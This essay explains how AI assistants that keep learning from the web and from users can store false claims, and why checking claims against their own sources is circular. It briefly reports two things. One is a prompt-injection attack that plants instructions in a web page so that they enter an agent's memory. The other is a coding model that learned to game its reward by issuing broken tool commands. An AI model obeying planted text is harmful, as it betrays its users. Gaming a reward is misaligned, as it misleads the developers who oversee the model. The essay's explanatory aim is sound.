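# Correctness guarantees for AI systems that keep learning from open sources

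## What does a correctness guarantee for a learning system promise?

A large language model produces text using its weights, the numerical settings that its developer adjusts during training on a very large body of writing. The world keeps changing after training ends, so developers have built ways for a released system to take in new material. It may keep a note of what a user wrote last month, or look up this morning's news before it answers. Continual learning is a change in what a system holds after deployment, in its weights or in a stored memory, as new material arrives. Some of that material is false. A correctness guarantee is a developer's promise, made in advance, about what the system will then hold. It specifies a property, the set of claims that have it, the assumptions under which it holds, and its strength. A claim is a single statement, true or false, that the system may accept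 or reject. The verifier is whatever determines whether the system accepts a claim, and may be a person, a program, another model or a measurement.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly worried about a different problem. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) define continual learning as learning a sequence of tasks without losing earlier skills, while using earlier knowledge to help with new tasks. Neither aim requires that what the system learns be true. Their example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it sees a face it doesn't recognise, it asks for the guest's name, takes some pictures, and learns to link the name to the face. They count data collected from people this way as free ground truth, but the robot would learn a false name just as easily.

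### Where new knowledge goes

A system can use new knowledge in three ways. The developer can train the model further, which changes the weights and so could affect every later answer. The system can write a note to a store outside the model and copy it back into the context window (the text that the model takes into account at one time) when it seems relevant. Or the system can fetch a document when answering, typically by web search, and use it without keeping it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) proposes checking whether a competence is in the weights by removing the stored or fetched text and seeing whether the competence remains. Fetching counts as continual learning only when the system also writes down what it read, because otherwise it keeps nothing from the document.

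Most deployed systems do not update their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is on the market, that Claude's apparent memory of a user is a separate database, and that ChatGPT and Gemini use retrieval when they search the web. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says the same of agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated training. New training also tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that it is hard to change one item in the weights selectively. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart gives trust as another reason, because users expect what worked yesterday to work today, and a model that kept learning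 might behave differently for different people. Researchers have experimented with writing new facts into weights, but Inc. Russia reported that nobody had yet tried one such method, from Georgia Tech, as a full system for keeping up with real news.

ChatGPT is an example of how much a stored memory can draw on. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature began in April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly on explicit request. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws up memories from past chats, and in 2026 it began to roll out a version that synthesises a whole memory from many conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the memory may also use files and connected applications such as Gmail, so text by strangers can get in alongside the user's own. According to the same help page, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts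 to improve its models, unless the user switches the setting off, so this information can also affect the weights, though more slowly.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does continually change the weights of one product, its coding model Composer, by retraining it on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Users' reactions and the test suite are, in effect, the verifier. They check whether the model's behaviour is useful, but no step establishes whether a statement about the world is true. The reward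 was also a flawed measure of behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Stored memory, then, currently matters most for whether what a system learns is true. People can inspect it and delete from it, though OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. But stored memory also preserves mistakes. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that errors spread within an unrestricted store and spoil later learning. Xu and colleagues describe an attack in which an instruction planted in a web page enters the store automatically and affects later sessions. Replacing the model may not help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the stores its agents built up remained useful when another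 model took them over, and presumably the errors in a store carry over too.

### Sources that nobody has vetted

An open-world source is one whose contents can change and haven't been vetted as a whole, such as the web or a stream of user messages. The name is similar to that of the open-world assumption in logic, under which a statement isn't false just because it is missing. For example, a village pharmacy might open on Sundays even if no web page mentions it. People make the opposite, closed-world assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that there is no 3:15 train because none is listed.

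*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) turns the two attitudes into rules for a verifier. A claim may assert several constraints, for example that a drug lowered blood pressure and that it did so in patients over sixty. The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint, and rejects it otherwise. The paper's open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it, and accepts it otherwise. This is more generous than the usual open-world assumption, which leaves a claim undecided if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. The difference is large for a system that stores whatever it accepts. The closed-world rule discards true claims that nobody wrote down, while the paper's open-world rule admits any invented claim too recent or too obscure for anyone to have contradicted. Leaving such claims undecided avoids both mistakes,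 but the system then accumulates claims it cannot act on.

### Five properties that pass for correctness

Suppose a user writes one evening in July that she is in Singapore and needs a restaurant for tonight, and the assistant stores the claim "the user is in Singapore". OpenAI uses a similar example to explain how its older memories went stale. The trip ends, but the system keeps suggesting takeaways in Singapore. By August the stored claim is false, but it still meets several standards that people easily mistake for truth.

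The claim has support, because the user says exactly this in a message, and a link from the memory to that message would be accurate. Support is a relation between a claim and a text, so it remains when the world changes but the text doesn't. The claim is also consistent with the assistant's other memories (a work trip in July, a liking for hotels with strong air conditioning). If the user now mentions a dentist's appointment in California, the new claim is true but conflicts with what the assistant already holds, so a verifier that judged claims by consistency would reject it.

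Retention, the keeping of earlier knowledge as new material comes in, can preserve errors. Research on catastrophic forgetting aims at retention by replaying old data, restricting changes to important weights or adding capacity for new skills, and each method protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, propose a memory that strengthens whatever repetition confirms and lets the rest fade. Theirs is an early design without experiments, but it carries a clear risk that a frequently repeated falsehood would outlast a truth that appeared only once. Product figures on recall don't establish correctness either. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own numbers, including a rise in factual recall from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026.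 Factual recall here means the ability to bring up and use what the user said, whether or not it was true.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency, and it is a property of a group of claims rather than of any single claim. Of the claims that a calibrated system holds at 80 percent, about 80 percent are true. The Singapore memory could be one of the false 20 percent even if the system is perfectly calibrated. Calibration therefore tells a user how many false claims to expect but does not remove them. It is unsettled whether anyone can verify such confidence figures in an open world. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk on what researchers had learned about the problem since 2016, still listed this as a question for future research.

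OpenAI's newer system updates stale memories. When the trip is over, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is usually an improvement, but the change is based on the plan and the calendar. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the assistant would replace an outdated plan with a false claim about the past, and that claim would still be consistent with everything it has stored.

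### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose an assistant encounters 1,000 new claims a week, one in five of them false, and must decide which to store. If it stores everything, it adds 200 false claims to its memory each week. It could keep a promise of "no false claims" by storing nothing, but then it would be useless. Any promise about false claims therefore also needs to state what share of true claims the system accepts. A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims it accepts, and its true acceptance rate is the share of true claims it accepts.

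Suppose that the developer promises that at most 2 percent of what the assistant stores is false. As it stands the sentence is too loose to test. A full guarantee has five parts:

| Part | In the assistant's case |
|---|---|
| Property | Truth, on the day of storing |
| Claims covered | Everything the assistant stores that week, and nothing that it merely fetches for one answer |
| Assumptions | One incoming claim in five is false; the verifier errs as often as it did in tests before release |
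| Strength | Probabilistic: the promise holds in at least 95 weeks out of 100 |
| Sign of a breach | An audit of stored claims, by a route that does not depend on their sources, turns up more false ones than chance allows |

Readers can easily overlook which claims a guarantee covers. Dietterich describes a program that sorted photographs of freshwater invertebrates into 54 groups with about 90 percent accuracy. Streams in the United States hold some 1,200 species of insect, and a field sample may also contain leaves and rubbish. The accuracy figure applied only to the 54 groups, and Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until somebody dealt with the other things a sample might contain.

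The strength of a guarantee determines what evidence would show a breach. A single counterexample disproves a guarantee of certainty, but an auditor testing a probabilistic guarantee has to count errors. Suppose the guarantee allows 2 percent of the stored claims to be false. If exactly 2 percent are false, a random sample of 100 claims will contain eight or more false ones only about once in a thousand audits, so finding eight would be strong evidence of a breach, while finding three would be almost no evidence. A guarantee that holds only in the long run, such as a promise that the system will eventually settle on the truth, is the weakest in practice. No finite record of errors can contradict it, because the system could still improve later.

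Xu and colleagues give a theoretical example. Their learner sees pairs of concepts with the correct result of combining them, and is then tested on all possible pairs. With *k* concepts there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. A frozen model with a store of *n* examples answers the stored pairs correctly. The theorem assumes that its accuracy on the other pairs is at most *a*, so its overall accuracy is at most *n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*. To reach a target accuracy *t* above *a*, the store therefore needs at least *N*(*t* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) examples. With 100 concepts, a ceiling of 60 percent and a target of 90 percent, it needs 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs. This bound is certain if the assumption holds, which a researcher can test on pairs held back from the store. Where the frozen model already reaches the target, the theorem gives no bound. The other half of the theorem is probabilistic. It shows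 that a suitable learner that changes its weights can reach the target, with a probability set as high as desired, from a number of examples that depends on the complexity of the rule. Both halves assume that every example carries the correct answer, and this is the first assumption to fail when the examples come from an open-world source.

Measured error rates show how thin the assistant's margin can be. Liu, Rao and colleagues tested eight commercial models, since overtaken by newer releases, on claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. On the clinical trials, GPT-5.4 accepted 80.2 percent of the supported claims and rejected 94.1 percent of the unsupported ones. If those rates carried over, the assistant would store about 642 true claims a week and 12 false ones, a false share of 1.8 percent, just within the promised limit. The reported sampling uncertainty is about three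 percentage points, which alone could put the false share anywhere from 0.9 to 2.7 percent.

They then wrote harder false claims, in which the evidence supports the most prominent part and the error is in a less noticeable one. GPT-5.4 rejected 88.7 percent of these, which would let 23 false claims a week into the store and raise the false share to 3.4 percent. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected only 60.6 percent, which would let in 79 false claims a week. A change in the sources can also raise the false share, even if the verifier stays the same. If half of the incoming claims were false instead of a fifth, nearly 7 percent of the store would be false at GPT-5.4's original rates.

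In all these figures, a claim counts as correct when the supplied evidence supports it. The researchers chose that evidence from published benchmarks and treated it as sound. The evidence an assistant finds on the open web may be unsound, so even a verifier that never misjudged support would store every false claim that its evidence supported.

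## Why is it circular to check knowledge against the sources it came from?

A verifier that assumes its evidence is correct needs a separate check on that evidence. A check of a claim or source is circular if it relies on that same source or on something derived from it. Suppose the assistant reads on a directory website that the village pharmacy is closed on Sundays, when it is actually open. Before storing the claim, the assistant rereads the page, finds the same hours on a second directory, and asks the model that read the page whether it read it correctly. All three checks pass, but they would have passed whatever the pharmacy's real hours were, because the second directory copied its hours from the first and the model has no information except the page.

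The best-known example of this circularity is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where someone buys a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that what the first says is true. The second copy could help if the first had a smudged figure, because a circular check can find errors that arose between the source and the reader. A second reading might also correct the assistant if it had misread "closed Mondays" as "closed Sundays", but no number of readings will find an error that was already in the source.

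### A perfect record from a test that could not fail

People make the same mistake when they test whether a source is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in which the mistake is harder to see. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out in steps. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no evidence about whether it does. Each day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

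1. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So today the reading matches the contents of the tank.

In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013), the gauge reads "full" on the first day and "¼" on the second. After ten days, Roxanne has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

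Each step looks sound on its own, since Roxanne can see the needle, the tank really is full, and the third statement follows from the other two. But step 3 compares the reading with a belief she took from that same reading. If the needle had been stuck at "full" for all ten days, she would still have believed the tank full each day and recorded ten matches. A gauge that showed random levels would also have given her ten matches. Titelbaum adds that generalizing from ten days to all days isn't the problem. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was always right.

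Real drivers can usually check a fuel gauge against something other than its own readings. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that the needle moves towards empty as a person drives and goes back up after she fills the tank. A driver who notices this has compared the gauge with something she knows independently of it. Titelbaum rules out this check by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add some fuel each day before she looks.

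She is then conducting what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation. He defines this as one in which the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation will not give her justification for the opposite claim, and knows that it will give her justification for the claim if the claim is true. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In his example, a king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so he learns nothing about the rumour, even if every story is true.

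A developer can apply the same test to a planned check by asking which result would count against the claim. This rules out the worst checks, which cannot fail, but a useful check must also fail more often for false claims than for true ones. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* describes a fortune teller who consults his crystal ball about whether crystal balls are reliable. The ball might indicate that they aren't, so the check can fail, but few people would be impressed if it indicated that they are.

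### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Passing a check multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does. In Roxanne's test both chances are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her ten matches do not change the odds.

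Many checks are partly circular. Suppose the assistant checks each of its 1,000 weekly claims once, and that 80 percent of them are true, as before. In a share *s* of cases the check leads back to the common origin, the single upstream source from which several apparently separate sources took the claim. These checks always pass. The remaining checks are independent of the origin, and pass 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. The verifier's true acceptance rate is then *s* + 0.9(1 − *s*), and its false acceptance rate is *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). The odds start at 4 to 1, and after a pass they are

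4 × (0.9 + 0.1*s*) / (0.1 + 0.9*s*).

| Share *s* of circular checks | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Claims that pass, of 1,000 | False claims among them | Probability of truth after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 740 | 20 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 870 | 110 | 0.874 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 91% | 974 | 182 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 |

Worse checks pass more claims and reject fewer true ones, so the figures that a developer can most easily monitor improve. Only the false acceptance rate reveals the problem, and measuring it requires a sample of claims with ground-truth labels obtained without relying on the sources being judged. Without such labels, a developer might well assume that all the checks are independent. If nine in ten were circular, the system would hold 974 claims at 97.3 percent confidence, and a user would expect about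 26 of them to be false when 182 were.

A failed check is equally informative at any *s* below 1, because only an independent check can fail. It lowers the probability that a claim is true from 0.80 to 0.31. But failures become rarer as *s* rises, falling from 260 in 1,000 checks at *s* = 0 to 26 at *s* = 0.9. If an assistant's checks hardly ever fail, its sources may be very good, or it may be checking claims against the same source they came from.

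Repeating the check can make up for some of the loss. The likelihood ratios multiply if each repetition has a fresh chance of reaching an independent source and the errors of these sources are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed (conditional independence). Under these conditions, about four passes at *s* = 0.5, or 26 at *s* = 0.9, provide as much evidence as one pass from a check known to be independent. At *s* = 1, no number of passes provides any evidence. Repeating a search that returns the same copied page each time doesn't help either, because it has no new chance of reaching an independent source.

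The table's figures also depend on circular checks being equally common for true and false claims, which may not be the case. Suppose false claims spread so widely that every check of one leads back to its origin, while only half the checks of true claims do. Passing a check would then lower the probability that a claim is true from 0.80 to 0.79.

### Why some philosophers accept the circle

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. Someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window can check by looking, but that uses the senses, and so does looking at a photograph of the scene. Alston considers a track-record argument in which a researcher collects a large sample of beliefs based on perception, finds that 97 percent are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The argument isn't logically circular, because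 the conclusion is not among the premises. But to accept the premises the researcher must already trust perception in practice, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. He calls a source basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability would have to draw on that source, and he thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

Stewart Cohen's problem of easy knowledge, published in 2002, shows why this circularity is hard to escape. If a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, they can learn too much too easily, as Roxanne does. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses another of Cohen's examples. Cohen and his son are shopping for a red table, and the son worries that the one they see may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen could answer that the table looks red, so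 it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This shouldn't reassure the boy, because a white table under red lights would look red too.

Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it does not solve the problem. They would have to learn about its reliability from some source, whose reliability they would also have to know first, and nobody has an endless supply of sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this difficulty to the ancient sceptics, who called it the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve concluded in 2003 that people must accept some easy knowledge or have no knowledge at all. This dilemma is a strong reason to take the defenders of circular arguments seriously.

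Alston's own defence relies on the order in which beliefs become justified. He holds that someone who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to think otherwise, is justified in believing there is a tree. She doesn't first need a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. If she did, she would presumably need another justified belief to support that one, and so on without end. So the premises of the track-record argument can be justified before its conclusion is, and can then justify it. Alston thinks her reasons are as good as before even if she notices the circle and loses confidence in the argument.

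This reply helps a person who relies on her eyes and wonders whether she has good reason to, because she may have one, but Alston admits that it doesn't help a person who really doubts the source, since that person will doubt the premises as well. He was more critical in a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. There he says that a crystal-ball gazer could also claim that if his method is reliable, then its record shows that it is, and that giving this answer to someone who asks which sources deserve trust is "to offer a stone instead of bread".

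Reliabilism, the theory that Vogel was attacking, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The theory is attractive because it lets people know things they can't defend in argument. But it also means that if the gauge works, all Roxanne's beliefs are justified, including her conclusion. Someone who doubts the gauge learns only that she is right if it works. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* tries to repair the theory by also requiring a method to agree sufficiently with the person's other methods. Crystal gazing fails this condition when the ball predicts a meeting with a beautiful stranger and nobody turns up. Roxanne fails it too, since she has never compared the gauge with anything. The repair does help a doubter, but it does so by requiring an independent check. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that philosophers shouldn't ban Roxanne's kind of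 reasoning altogether, and that a fairly modest restriction on it would be enough to rescue reliabilism.

Bondy thinks that such arguments never justify their conclusions, even on a reliabilist view. Many unreliable sources could produce the same perfect record, so the record is no reason to trust any of them. If there was already some reason to trust the source, the circular argument adds nothing to it. This agrees with the likelihood ratio of 1. Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge on the first day, because nobody should trust a source on any subject without some prior justification for thinking it reliable. A learning system that followed this rule would store nothing from an unknown website until it had some other reason to think the site reliable. The rule is safe, but the system would need to start with some sources it already trusts,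 and the sceptic could ask the same question about those.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ernest Sosa's defence, which distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge needs only a true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also needs a coherent view of how one's sources work and why they are reliable. This captures a real difference between getting things right and understanding why one does. But Cohen and Van Cleve objected that a person can build the coherent view by the same circular reasoning. Because a false view can also be coherent, a doubter gains little from it.

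In *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, Lynch and Silva (2016) compare two women who have the same experience of seeing a lake. Susan believes that there is a lake. Sally believes that there isn't, because she thinks she is living in a computer simulation, but she gets by well because she acts as if the lake were there. Each woman can compile an excellent track record for her way of forming beliefs by using it to check itself, but neither record should persuade the other woman. Lynch and Silva think that Susan could hardly be blamed if she became less confident after noticing this. But if Alston is right, she could also justifiably believe that she has good grounds for full confidence, and it seems hypocritical to believe that while being less than fully confident. They take this conflict to be a hidden problem for Alston's position.

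In 2004, Crispin Wright argued instead that people are entitled to trust their basic sources by default, without evidence, because no enquiry could begin otherwise. He was developing an idea from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, that some propositions stay fixed, like the hinges of a door, so that others can move. This approach has the merit of making its assumption explicit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it shows only that trusting the sources is sensible in practice, which sceptics never denied, and gives no reason to think the sources are accurate.

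All these defences are most convincing for sources that nobody can do without. People can learn about the physical world only through their senses, but Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and anyone can telephone the pharmacy. Whether a source is basic depends on what else is available, and an AI system may have fewer alternatives than a person. For an assistant that reaches the world only through web search, the web as a whole is very nearly a basic source. But the assistant's developer, who gives the guarantee, can use a telephone. The user who wants a guarantee is in the doubter's position, because she is asking whether the assistant's sources can be trusted. A circular argument cannot answer her, even if Alston is right that it can justify a belief.

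### Three circles in AI systems

Developers often use a language model as the verifier because it is cheap and can read any text. In the simplest arrangement, the model checks its own answers. If it answers that a pharmacy closes on Sundays, that answer comes from its weights or from a page in its context window. When it then checks the answer, it uses the same weights and the same page. A false statement in its training text can therefore affect both the answer and the verdict.

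Some errors come from a model's own mistakes rather than from false text. For example, a model may multiply two long numbers incorrectly, but it can catch the error by dividing the product by one of them, because the division is a different calculation. Self-judgement should therefore work better for claims that a model can work out than for those it can only recall, such as a pharmacy's opening hours. The wording of the request can make a model's check of its own claims seem more independent than it is. A developer might instruct the model to act as a strict fact-checker, and it might then reject more claims. But if it has no other information about the pharmacy, it will reject true and false opening hours at about the same rate, so the assistant will store fewer claims and about the same share of them will be false.

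Another company's model may repeat the same error if both companies trained on much the same public text. It looks more like a second opinion because its weights are different, so an accident that affected one model need not affect the other, but both may have learned the wrong hours from the same directory. Counting the models that agree doesn't show how often their agreement comes from a shared source, so that has to be measured. The overlap may be larger still if the checking model was trained on the output of the model it checks, because it could then have learned that model's own mistakes.

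Web search produces a third circular check. A search for the pharmacy's hours may return ten sites that look different but all took the hours from one directory. Some may have reworded them, which hides the copying. Even a respectable local newspaper could print the hours after consulting the directory, and the directory could later cite the newspaper as confirmation. An assistant that followed the citation might stop at the newspaper without finding that its hours came from the directory.

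An assistant can also be the source of the claim it is checking. If it writes a false claim into its memory in March and retrieves the note in June, it may treat the note as evidence that the claim is true. The newest version of ChatGPT's memory could have this problem because it draws on many past conversations, which include the assistant's own replies. A user might also publish an assistant's answer on a web page that a later search finds. Labeling each note with the claim's source would at least let a verifier exclude the assistant's own earlier words.

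Circular checks like these can produce many passes. Suppose the assistant finds the pharmacy's hours on ten copied sites, approves them itself, and then gets approval from a second model that learned from the same directory. The hours have now passed twelve checks, but together these are no better evidence than Roxanne's ten matches. One phone call to the pharmacy would be better evidence than all twelve.

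### What self-consistency can catch

Another common check needs no outside source. A program asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. This check is still circular, but it can be useful, and a puzzle from Barnett shows why.

Raymond is visiting an island of knights, who always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett rightly says that Raymond cannot establish that the man is a knight by trusting his word. But suppose Raymond only treats the answer as data. If the three types are equally common, the chance that the man is a knight rises from 33 to 40 percent, because a fool would say no half the time. If Raymond asks four more times and hears yes each time, the chance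 rises to 49 percent, assuming a fool would choose afresh each time. Raymond has then almost ruled out a fool, but the chance will never get above 50 percent, because a knave would also say yes every time.

A language model that has no information about a question may guess differently on each attempt, but one that has learned a falsehood from its training text will repeat it consistently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made a similar point about perception. People would notice if their vision were randomly unreliable, because they would end up with many inconsistent beliefs, but they might go on trusting it if it were unreliable in a systematic way.

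Semantic entropy is a way of measuring how much a model's answers vary. A program samples, say, ten answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "in 1874" and "the year was 1874" count as one answer. Usually another model decides which answers belong together. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose the question is when a little-known composer was born, and the ten answers are split four, three, two and one among four different years. The entropy is 1.85 bits, so a verifier with a limit of, say, one bit would reject the answer. If all ten answers give the same year, the entropy is zero and the answer passes, even if the model learned a wrong date from a popular website. Entropy depends only on the share of answers that give each year, so a stable error gets the same score as stable knowledge.

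The check can still remove a lot of errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are false, 150 of them unstable and 50 stable. The verifier rejects 90 percent of the unstable errors, along with 5 percent of the true answers, because a model's answers may vary on things it half knows. It accepts 760 true answers and 65 false ones, so the false share falls from 20 percent to 7.9 percent. But 50 of those 65 are stable errors. Even if more samples let the verifier catch every unstable error without rejecting any more true answers, 6.2 percent of the accepted answers would still be false. These proportions are invented, and finding the real ones would require ground-truth labels, because a developer can't tell from a low entropy score whether the model has few stable errors or many.

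In a system that learns, the check also gets weaker with use. Suppose the model is unsure of the composer's birth year, but seven of its ten answers happen to agree on a wrong one. The entropy may then be low enough for the assistant to store that year in its memory. The next time somebody asks, the system copies the note into the context window and all ten answers repeat it, so the entropy is zero and the check can no longer detect the error. Fetched pages can have the same effect, because ten answers based on the same false page will probably agree. A developer can avoid some of this by removing the note and the page before sampling. This is a fairer test of what the model itself would answer, but it cannot settle questions about events after the model's training ended.

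## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

Suppose the assistant finds ten websites that all list the village pharmacy as open on Sundays, and that a site is four times as likely to list those hours if they are right as if they are wrong. One listing has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 80 percent. If each site's owner phoned the pharmacy and the sites' errors are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, and ten listings raise even odds to about a million to one. If nine of the sites copied the tenth, all ten listings together still have a ratio of 4.

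The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related theorem about voting in 1785. If voters decide independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. When nine voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The theorem is much of the reason for asking several sources or several models, but independence is hard to achieve and can fail without any copying. For example, ten site owners who all phoned the pharmacy might have heard the same out-of-date recording.

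### How many sources is a group worth?

Most groups of sources fall somewhere between ten separate enquiries and ten copies. The error correlation *r*, averaged over all pairs of sources, measures where. It is 0 if the sources' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same claims. A group of *n* sources is then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, which is its effective number of sources. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

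A source scores 1 for each claim it gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. If this score has variance σ² and any two sources' scores have correlation *r*, the average score of *n* sources has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average score of *m* independent sources has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Error correlation *r* | Ten sources are worth | A hundred sources are worth | Ceiling for any number (1/*r*) |
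|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and ninety more of the same kind add almost nothing. Adding to the original ten one source whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the figure to 2.2. These figures describe the spread of an average, not the probability that a majority is right, and two groups with the same average correlation can fail in quite different ways.

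### Does coherence make truth more likely?

Sources often make different claims that fit together. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when individually unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable. Coherentists go further and hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued against this view in *What Price Coherence?* (1994) with a detective story. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that credible witnesses saw him commit it. Another credible witness claims to have seen him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the alibi witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but she has added a claim, and a set of claims can never be more likely to be entirely true than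 a smaller set it contains. Klein and Warfield concluded that greater coherence does not make truth more likely.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the reports. The detective has also gained evidence about the twin, and she needs to know how probable the story is given everything people have told her. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), therefore asked whether coherence makes a set of claims more probable when independent, partly reliable sources report them. They found that even then, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more probable, other things being equal.

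Suppose two sets of three claims each have a 10 percent chance that all three claims are true. In set A, there is a 30 percent chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60 percent chance that all three are. In set B, there is a 90 percent chance that exactly two are false. Three independent sources now report one claim each. If a source is four times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the probability that the whole set is true rises to 54 percent for A and 64 percent for B. If a source is only a third more likely to report a true claim, the figures are 17.3 percent for A and 16.5 percent for B. The order reverses although the claims, and so their coherence, are the same. Bovens and Hartmann kept a partial ranking, which compares only some pairs of sets.

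Coherence still has some value under two conditions that Olsson emphasised. The reports must be at least partly independent, and each must provide some evidence by itself. If ten independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1, their combined ratio is also 1, so their agreement provides no evidence.

Where both conditions hold, agreement on an unlikely detail is especially strong evidence. Suppose two witnesses each have a 50 percent chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise name a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, the one a witness names is 75 percent likely to be guilty, and 90 percent likely if the second witness names the same person. With 100 suspects, the probability is only 50.5 percent after one witness but 99 percent after two agree, because they would hardly ever pick the same wrong name by chance. But if both had seen the same photograph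 in a newspaper, they could easily pick the same wrong name.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Agreement can also show how accurate the sources are, even if nobody knows which claims are true. Take three conditionally independent verifiers with accuracies *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and assume that each is as likely to err on a true claim as on a false one. Verifiers 1 and 2 give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

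*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

which rearranges to

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

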